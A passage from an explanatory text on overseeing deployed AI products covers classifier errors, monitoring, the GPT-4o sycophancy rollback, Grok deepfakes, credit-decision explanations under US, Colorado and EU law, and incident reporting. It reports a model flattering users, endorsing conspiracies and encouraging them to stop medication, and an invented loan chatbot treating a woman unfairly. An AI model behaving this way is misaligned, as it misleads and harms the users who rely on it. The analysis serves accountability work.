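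Looking at whole accounts helps, but less than it might seem. With the first classifier, an innocent user who has 50 conversations in a month has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% chance of at least one flag. If the provider acts only after five flags, the chance falls to about one in 7,000. Both figures assume that the errors are unrelated, and they usually aren't. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged harmless requests for résumé help, questions about security programming, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. An innocent user who plays the game every week could quickly collect five flags.

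The same classifiers missed much of what Anthropic wanted to catch. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit material. The researchers treated another Claude model's ratings as correct, so they would not have noticed any mistake that model shared with the classifiers.

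### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user may not know the rule, or the harm is slight | Determined users ignore it |
| Refusal | The request is harmful in itself | It also stops people with good reasons for asking |
| Feature limit | One feature causes most of the harm | Everyone loses some of the feature |
| Account ban | Someone breaks the rules repeatedly, or accounts work together | A mistaken ban is serious, and offenders can open new accounts |
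| Rollback | An update caused the fault and the earlier version was better | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Withdrawal | No available version is safe enough | Every legitimate user loses the product |

The more a response would hurt an innocent person, the more certain the provider should be before using it. If the first classifier above triggered a message with a helpline number, 9,999 people would see it unnecessarily and most would forget it. If it triggered a ban, about 105 innocent users would lose their accounts for every guilty one. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically because of a Clio result, and it generally does not ban someone for one sexually explicit request. It did remove a network of accounts that made such requests, because the accounts were working together.

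Harmless unexpected use needs none of these responses. Refusing may also be wrong when an unexpected use puts the user at risk, because someone in distress still needs help. The provider may have to make its product safe for a purpose it never advertised.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Dai and colleagues mention complaints that it had endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

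OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on measures such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, then making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

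For example, suppose the main measure gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' votes give them 6 and 9. If the main measure counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 5.8. If it counts for only 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.4 to 6.8, even though the individual scores are the same.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the fault, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user trial had gone well, and later called this "the wrong call".

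Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's written principles for the model already had a section against flattering people. Nobody had turned that section into a test that could stop a release.

After the release, users posted examples online and tried new prompts to test how far the model's flattery went, much as people had tested Twitter's photo cropping. OpenAI spent two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

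Dai and colleagues credit the public complaints with alerting OpenAI to the fault. OpenAI mentions user feedback as one of several signals, so it is hard to know how long the rollback would have taken without the complaints. The fault was also unusually easy to publicise, because it seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

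- It would add tests for flattery.
- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if user trials went well.
- It would give more weight to the judgement of expert testers.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The second change addresses the actual mistake, since OpenAI's testers had warned it and it overruled them. But the company did not say how serious a tester's doubts must be to stop a release. The next team whose trial users are happy but whose expert tester has doubts will still have to make a difficult judgement, probably under pressure to release.

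### Emotional support and reports of crisis

OpenAI admitted in the same account that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. An outsider watching the forum could have seen the increase almost as it happened, but could not have told from the posts how common such use was or what caused it.

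OpenAI published its first detailed figures on users in crisis on 27 October 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Adding the two figures would count some people twice because the groups overlap.

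As in the classifier example, false positives make these estimates uncertain. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania even if nobody had symptoms. The true number could also be higher, because a detector misses people who don't express their distress clearly. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

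By then the company had retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It had also given users easier access to crisis helplines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It reported these results:

| Area | Fall in unsatisfactory answers in live use | Fall in undesired answers, judged by clinicians | Score on automated tests |
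|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The first and third columns of results compare the new model with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The automated tests use difficult conversations that OpenAI chose because models often handle them badly, so a 92% score does not mean that 8% of ordinary answers go wrong.

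All three kinds of evidence point to a real improvement. The clinicians' ratings are probably the most convincing because people with relevant training compared the answers, but the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's announcement also gave no starting rate for the falls in bad answers during live use. A drop from 20% to 7% and a drop from 2% to 0.7% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many people with a bad answer. None of these figures measures what happened to the users afterwards.

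OpenAI rolled back the flattering update within days, but it took months to report measured improvements here. One reason is that it had no better version to restore, since the clinicians rated GPT-4o worse than the new model. Another is that complaints, which had exposed the flattery, were less likely in these cases. Someone with a delusion may be pleased when a chatbot agrees with it, and a relative may find the conversation only after a crisis. The Australian Psychological Society noted that OpenAI was facing criticism over users' deaths by suicide, including a lawsuit from the family of an American high school student.

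OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025, reports emerged that people were using it to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent (Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, people made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. Victims who didn't use Grok or X could not protect themselves by changing their settings or closing an account.

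At the start of January 2026, X's safety account responded to sexual deepfakes made with Grok by warning that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A warning suits people who don't know the rule, but few of the people making these images can have thought their victims would approve. Relying on a warning also left the company pursuing offenders one by one while the feature kept producing the images.

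xAI later pledged to do better. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. This does not prove that people could still make such images as easily as before, because some of the pictures may have been old. It does show that limiting what a tool produces is only half of the job. The company also has to find and delete what people made before the limit.

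The UK regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 3 February, Ofcom said the investigation could not include xAI, which built the image tool, because the Online Safety Act limits Ofcom's power over images that people create with standalone chatbots (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026)). Ofcom could examine only whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on its network.

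Ofcom used information from X and also planned its own test of X and Grok. According to Digital Policy Alert, it announced that its researchers would carry out the test in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on handling reports and complaints.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) also describes a separate fault found during the inquiry. In certain circumstances, users who had not proved their age could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had still reached no finding on the images that prompted it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom also warned technology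 companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### The EU ban on "nudification"

The European Commission is investigating the Grok affair under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content and very large ones to assess the wider risks they create. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the EU's AI Act has also, since 2 December 2026, banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell such systems in the EU or put them into service, and nobody may use them there.

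The ban also covers AI systems that were not made for this purpose. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards to prevent the creation of such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law if the safeguards are too weak, even if the terms of use forbid sexual images. Before the ban, providers could more easily blame users for such images.

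Consent will be hard to apply in practice because a photo doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed. The safest course for a provider of an image generator is therefore to refuse to make any realistic sexual image of someone who might be identifiable. That will also stop some adults from altering pictures of themselves, which seems a reasonable tradeoff given how easily one photo can humiliate someone who never consented. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

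National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. App stores and other large platforms are much easier to reach than an anonymous website, and the European Commission says in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that it has also asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep these apps off their services.

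On the first afternoon of the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

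One afternoon is too short a time to judge a law, especially as the operators had known for months that it was coming and could have waited to see whether anyone would enforce it. It is harder to dismiss Vergnolle's question of whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The new ban fills a gap because it applies to the makers of the tools as well as to the platforms where the images spread. But regulators were slow to use the powers they already had, and they could be just as slow to use the new ones.

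### How much monitoring is justified

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Scanning all of those conversations to catch a few offenders intrudes on everyone, and the mistakes fall mostly on innocent people. Some groups are affected more than others, as the programmers and Dungeons & Dragons players show. Some people may also stop asking for help if they think somebody is watching, which would be especially bad for those in distress. Tamkin and colleagues accept that users may see a tool like Clio as invasive, and that someone could misuse it to threaten privacy or civil liberties.

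However, monitoring can also help protect people whom the product harms without their having any say in it. Without monitoring, a provider would have missed the accounts that worked together, and OpenAI could not have estimated how many of its users were in crisis. Monitoring can also reduce over-blocking by revealing mistakes that the provider can then correct. Anthropic studied real conversations and discovered that its classifiers were flagging harmless résumés.

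The objection is therefore a good argument against careless monitoring but a weak one against all monitoring. If aggregate results would answer the question, a provider has no good reason to let its staff read individual conversations. If it needs to identify someone, a person should review the evidence before any ban, and the user should be able to appeal. A provider should also explain clearly how studying general patterns differs from investigating accounts, since users can easily mistake a promise about the first for a promise about the second.

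Sometimes the provider can avoid the conflict by changing the product. Users were posting Grok's images publicly on X, so the company could have limited the feature without reading anyone's private conversations.

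## What companies must report and explain after launch

A bank that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, even if nothing went wrong. A provider whose system causes serious harm may have to report it to a regulator, but a document that satisfies a regulator may be useless to an applicant who was refused a loan. Companies have to tell the public much less, and most of what they publish about their own faults is voluntary.

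### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

A US lender usually has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the lender must send an adverse action notice under Regulation B that gives the specific, principal reasons or explains how to ask for them. It must also send a notice when it closes a customer's account or worsens the account's terms.

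Lenders must "disclose the actual reasons for denial", according to a passage from the regulation's official commentary published by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus. This applies even if the applicant would not see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. A lender can't meet this duty by citing its "internal standards" or by telling applicants that their score was too low.

The CFPB applied this duty to AI in two guidance documents. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when the complexity of their algorithms makes those reasons hard to identify. In the second document, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders could not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate. For example, a lender whose model penalises career breaks should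 not tick "length of employment" for a woman who has spent three years in her present job.

The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reported that the CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

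The guidance is therefore no longer in effect, but the duty remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The Bureau did not change the notice rules when it rewrote other parts of the regulation in 2026. A lender that treated the withdrawal as permission to use a model it can't explain would take a considerable risk, since applicants can sue under the Act themselves. But applicants no longer have a federal regulator publicly committed to holding lenders to the guidance's reading of the law.

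### How a lender finds the principal reasons

Even with a simple model, the principal reason can depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. In this invented example, a lender adds up points for three factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 60.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 20 | 23 |
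| Time in work in the past five years | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 46 | 68 | 61 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in time in work (12 points) when she is compared with all applicants, and in credit history (11 points) when she is compared with those who just passed. The official commentary accepts both methods, so a lender that gave only one reason could choose either reason. Giving both mostly solves this problem. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

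More complex models don't simply add points. Suppose a model refuses only people who have both a short credit history and a recent career break. Removing either factor would have got an applicant with both approved, so asking which one was the real cause makes little sense.

A common way to divide the responsibility is to calculate Shapley values. The analyst starts with an applicant who has neither problem, adds the problems one at a time in every order, and averages the change that each one makes. The outcome changes only when the analyst adds the second problem, whether that is the short history or the break. Each problem therefore gets half the responsibility, and the notice should include both.

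The result still depends on the starting applicant, and software usually approximates these values for a large model. A lender should therefore test the reasons it sends out. It can change the named factor and run the application again. If the score hardly changes, the lender should probably recheck the reason, though two overlapping factors can hide each other's effect.

An accurate notice can still frustrate the applicant, because the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her or how much it would need to change. The lender can list "length of credit history" without saying how long a history would have been acceptable. The applicant then knows which facts to check for mistakes, but not what would get her approved.

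### Customers who get credit on poor terms

Under Regulation B, a lender takes adverse action when it refuses the terms an applicant asked for, unless it offers other terms and the applicant accepts or uses them. Someone who gets a card with a $1,000 limit and starts spending therefore usually has no right to be told why the limit is low, as some Apple Card customers discovered. A lender could avoid having to explain many of its decisions by approving doubtful applicants for very small amounts.

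Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps some of these customers. A lender that charges someone a higher interest rate because of her credit report must generally send her a risk-based pricing notice or disclose her credit score. She can then check the report for errors. But these disclosures cover the factors that affected her credit score, which may differ from those that affected the lender's own model. A low credit limit at the normal interest rate doesn't trigger these disclosures.

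### Colorado's new law

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will give people a right to an explanation when they are refused and, in some cases, when they are offered poor terms. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care or essential public services. Like the EU's AI Act, it distinguishes deployers from the companies that supply the technology, which it calls developers.

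The law counts prices or terms as an "adverse outcome" if they are materially worse than those offered to similar customers and likely to limit or fundamentally alter someone's access to a service. A lender may argue that a card with a $1,000 limit still gives the customer access to credit, or that a customer with a short credit file isn't similar to one with a long file. But the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, suggest a broad reading. One of their examples of an adverse outcome is a tenant having to pay a $2,500 deposit when others paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for a flat of the same size.

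Deployers will have duties at several points:

- Before the decision, they must give notice that they use the technology. A prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. They must also explain the person's rights and how to find out which system and what kinds of data they used.
- If the person asks, they must explain how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.
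- For at least three years, they must keep the records needed to show that they complied. These may include version numbers and logs of changes.

Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and training data, and must notify them of material updates. They can do this through public release notes if they also alert each deployer directly. If a bank's approvals suddenly change, these notices should help it check whether the vendor has just altered the model.

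The Act does not explicitly require deployers to give reasons for a decision, but the August draft does. As in federal law, "credit score and length of employment" would be enough, but a reference to internal policies would not. If a reason is based on an inference, such as a guess about someone's socioeconomic status from her address and job history, the deployer must identify the inference and the data behind it. If a reason is based on a risk score, the deployer must disclose the score. The deployer must also disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal and name every source of the data to anyone who asks.

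A deployer that cannot explain how the technology influenced a decision would break Colorado's proposed rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool in the state if its vendor can't supply the principal reasons for individual results. For some products, this duty to explain may matter more than the explanations applicants read.

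The Department of Law revised the draft on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions still went beyond the Act, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. The department had kept the January date but promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied, reasonably, that this promise isn't binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the state must adopt final rules by 1 January, so companies may have very little time to read them.

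Lenders that already send a federal adverse action notice don't have to send a second one if the first also meets Colorado's requirements. The August draft would accept the federal notice once the lender adds the information about the system and the customer's rights. Oddly, a bank that sends someone's card debt to a collector because of an inference from her location would have to tell her about the inference, but could rely on the less detailed federal notice if it refused her a loan for the same reason.

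### Correction, human review and enforcement in Colorado

The right to correct data covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. A borrower can have a wrongly recorded missed payment removed, but she must ask for a review if she wants the lender to reconsider the decision based on it. The reviewer must be properly trained and have the power to overturn the decision. They must look at the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the system.

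Much will depend on what counts as "commercially reasonable". Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes. The 5,000 reviews would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time employee's work for a year. A large lender would struggle to call this unreasonable, though a small one with more complicated cases might have a better argument.

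The Act has many exemptions. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms generally count as complying, and most health-care organisations are exempt except when they act as employers. Fraud prevention and advertising fall outside the Act. A general chatbot is also exempt if nobody intends or markets it for these decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids them. An employer that uses such a chatbot to rank applicants probably can't rely on this exemption, because the employer intends the forbidden use.

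Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. Each violation can cost a company up to $20,000, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026). Until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct a violation if the Attorney General thinks correction is possible, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, which is very little for a law that covers every lender, landlord and employer in the state that uses this technology.

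California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that they apply only when the technology substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's also cover tools that merely assist it. A lender that has a trained employee properly review every application could therefore be covered by Colorado's rules but not California's. California goes further in other ways, generally requiring businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn them.

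### What the repeal removed

Colorado's new law replaced an AI Act that the state passed in 2024 but never enforced. That Act would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination by their algorithms, assess each high-risk system's impact every year and run a risk management programme. Levi and Ghaemmaghami note that the new law contains none of these duties. The new law also dropped the duty to notify the Attorney General about high-risk systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

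Businesses had called the 2024 Act unworkable, and the governor had asked for changes when he signed it. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the Act, and the federal government moved to join the case. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the lawsuit could still delay the new law, because a court order had paused enforcement of the old Act and any replacement. In November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the new law's start date.

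The hypothetical lender that rejects people with career breaks would have had to look for the gap between women and men under the 2024 Act. The new Act requires it to tell each woman that her career break counted against her, but nobody has to count how many of those notices went to women.

State discrimination law still applies, and the new Act clarifies who is liable when a lender breaks it. Courts must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used its system as intended. Neither can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, so a vendor that sells a bank a biased credit model can't make the bank pay the vendor's share of the damages.

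### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

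| | US federal credit law | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The lender | The deployer | The affected person |
| Time limit | Usually 30 days after a complete application | 30 days after the decision | None specified |
| Explanation | Principal reasons | The decision and the system's role; also principal reasons under the draft rules | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
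| Poor terms that the customer accepted | Usually not covered | Covered if they seriously affect access | Covered if the effects are significant enough |
| Start date | In force | 1 January 2027 | In practice, December 2027 |

The EU right may cover a very low credit limit that US federal law doesn't cover. Its main weakness is that people have to ask for an explanation, and someone who doesn't suspect a problem has little reason to. Article 86 also doesn't define "main elements", so European lenders have less guidance than American ones on what counts as a specific reason. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and data protection law gives people some rights to information about automated decisions.

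### What companies must tell EU regulators

EU law goes further than Colorado's by requiring providers of high-risk systems to look for faults and correct them. The AI Act defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience of a system in use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Each provider must have a written monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation and must collect performance data throughout the system's life.

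If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and tell the deployers. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

Deployers have to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they think the system poses such a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. When they identify a serious incident, they must tell the provider first. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on EU data protection, recommends combining automatic logs with conversations with the people affected, since logs record what a system did but not how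 it harmed anyone.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permitted time depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement affecting people in several countries | 2 days |
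| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

Few companies have these duties yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys.

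The articles on monitoring plans, incident reports and explanations are in a separate chapter from the main high-risk duties. But they depend on the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so lenders can probably expect all these duties to begin together. Systems already in use when the duties begin generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

### One lending failure under the EU rules

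In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a Spanish bank uses a new credit model from a German vendor. On 1 March the vendor releases an update that gives more weight to career breaks. On 10 April the bank's monthly check shows that its approval rate for women has fallen from 58% to 45%, while the rate for men is still 60%. By 12 April its analysts find that the extra weight does not improve predictions of default.

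The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", though it doesn't mention unfairness. A 2004 EU directive bans unjustified sex discrimination in access to services, including indirect discrimination through a rule that looks neutral. The gap that the bank found on 10 April is therefore a warning, and the discovery on 12 April that nothing justifies it probably makes it a serious incident. If career breaks had been a strong predictor of default and there had been no fairer alternative, the bank could have refused just as many women without having an incident to report.

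The companies would then have to act in roughly this order:

1. The bank stops using the updated model and immediately tells the vendor. It then tells the national authority, which for a bank is usually the financial supervisor.
2. The vendor investigates and reports to the Spanish authority by 27 April. The 15 days appear to run from the day the bank became aware, so a bank that waits a week before calling uses up half of the vendor's time. If the same update has harmed women in several other countries, the deadline may be 14 April.
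3. The vendor corrects or withdraws the update and warns the other banks that use it. It should keep a copy of the faulty version, because it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before it has told the authority.
4. The authority informs the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

None of these steps requires anyone to contact the women the bank refused between 1 March and 12 April. A woman who asked for an explanation in March might have learned, correctly, that her employment history counted against her, but she would not automatically be told that the bank later found no good reason to count it. She may have rights under discrimination or data protection law, but she would first have to suspect that she had reason to use them.

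The duty to report also depends on a company's own judgement that it has infringed the law. Analysts who record a gap but never finish investigating it may never reach that judgement. A regulator should therefore ask to see unresolved gaps as well as reported incidents.

### What US regulators can demand

The United States has no general equivalent for lending models, so regulators mostly have to ask for the information. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

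Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

The FTC is relying on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It can test voluntary promises by comparing what a company told the public with what its staff wrote at the time. An inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the documents may never become public. An inquiry also tends to begin only after something has made the regulator suspicious, while the EU's monitoring duty applies from the start.

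A separate Colorado law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require chatbot operators to have procedures for responding to users at risk of suicide or self-harm and to report to the Attorney General every year. The Attorney General can require measurements of how well the safeguards work. Under the August draft, an acceptable method for measuring suicidal thoughts is one that researchers have tested and validated, which would make it harder for a company to invent a method that makes its safeguards look good.

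### What companies tell the public

Companies publish three main kinds of document about products already in use. A post-mortem explains a particular failure, a change note describes an update, and a transparency report gives figures or policies for a longer period. People outside the company cannot rely heavily on any of these documents unless they can check the claims.

Suppose the invented lender announces that it has "made its credit decisions fairer". The claim is too vague to be wrong. It could instead publish this:

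> Version 4.2 went live on 3 May and no longer uses career breaks. In the four weeks before the change, we approved 42% of 2,000 women and 60% of 2,000 men. In the four weeks after it, we approved 55% of 2,000 women and 60% of 2,000 men.

This version includes a date, a specific change, the number of applicants and the same measurement before and after. A regulator with access to the records could confirm it. Journalists couldn't check the figures themselves, but they could ask why a five-point gap remains and whether it is still there in August.

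Outsiders can check more of a company's account when they can repeat its test, as they could with Twitter's photo cropping model. OpenAI's account of why a ChatGPT update was too flattering is harder to check, because readers can't confirm the cause without the training data and the models. They can still hold the company to its promise of new tests.

OpenAI reported precise percentage improvements but left out the starting rates, so readers could learn little from them. The public reports on Upstart's credit model left out the exact approval ratios. Both disclosures were better than none. A company may have good reasons to protect customers' data or trade secrets, but a total approval rate for women seems unlikely to reveal either.

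Under the August draft, Colorado deployers could also tell people how their results compare with everyone else's. For example, they could list a system's five most common outputs and the percentage of people who received each one the year before. A customer with a $1,000 credit limit would know whether most people got the same limit or only one in 50 did. This disclosure is optional, and the lenders with the most surprising results have the least reason to make it.

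### Disclosure without a duty to fix the fault

Explanations help people whose data are wrong, especially in Colorado, where they will be able to ask for a new decision. A duty to explain can also improve products before anyone complains, because a lender that must give accurate reasons has to choose a model whose decisions it can explain.

Publicity sometimes leads companies to fix their products even when no law requires it, as it probably did after *Gender Shades*. But a small lender's customers may never compare their notices, so a problem with its decisions may never become public.

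Disclosure helps people much less when a company treats them unfairly by applying its own rules correctly. Suppose the invented lender refuses 200 women because of career breaks and sends each of them an honest notice. Each woman learns the reason, but she can't change her past and doesn't know about the other 199. The lender has met its duty to explain, and the rule stays in place.

Those notices could still become evidence in a discrimination case if someone collects them and the law covers unintended effects. Some state laws cover such effects, but federal credit law may not after the 2026 change to Regulation B. The EU's duty to correct faults is therefore a much stronger protection as written, but it won't apply to most lenders for another year, and nobody knows yet how strictly regulators will enforce it.

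A regulator could make the American notices much more useful by requiring lenders to count the reasons for refusal separately for women and men, using estimates where they don't record sex. This would be a modest addition, since lenders already have to work out the reasons for each refusal. If career breaks appeared in 20% of the refusals sent to women and 4% of those sent to men, the lender could no longer treat each case as an isolated decision. The rules would still have to require the lender to act on the result.

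## How product teams turn a complaint into a requirement

Whether a company acts because the law requires it or because it wants to keep its customers, someone on staff has to turn the complaint into work engineers can do. A complaint usually describes one bad experience, but engineers need to know what the product did wrong, how often it does so, and how to tell when they have fixed it.

In an invented case, a bank's website has a loan assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about borrowing and gives customers who qualify a link to the application form. The bank rents the underlying language model from a provider and writes the instructions the model follows in every conversation. A customer complains that she told the assistant she was back at work after eight months of parental leave and asked about a $15,000 loan. It advised her to wait until her income was "more established" and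 did not give her the link. Her husband, who earns the same, asked about the same loan and got the link at once. The bank lends to anyone with a high enough salary and three recent payslips, and she has both.

### From the complaint to its cause

The employee who receives the complaint saves the conversation and the versions of the model and instructions that were in use that day. Without those details, the team might test a system that has since changed and conclude that the customer was mistaken.

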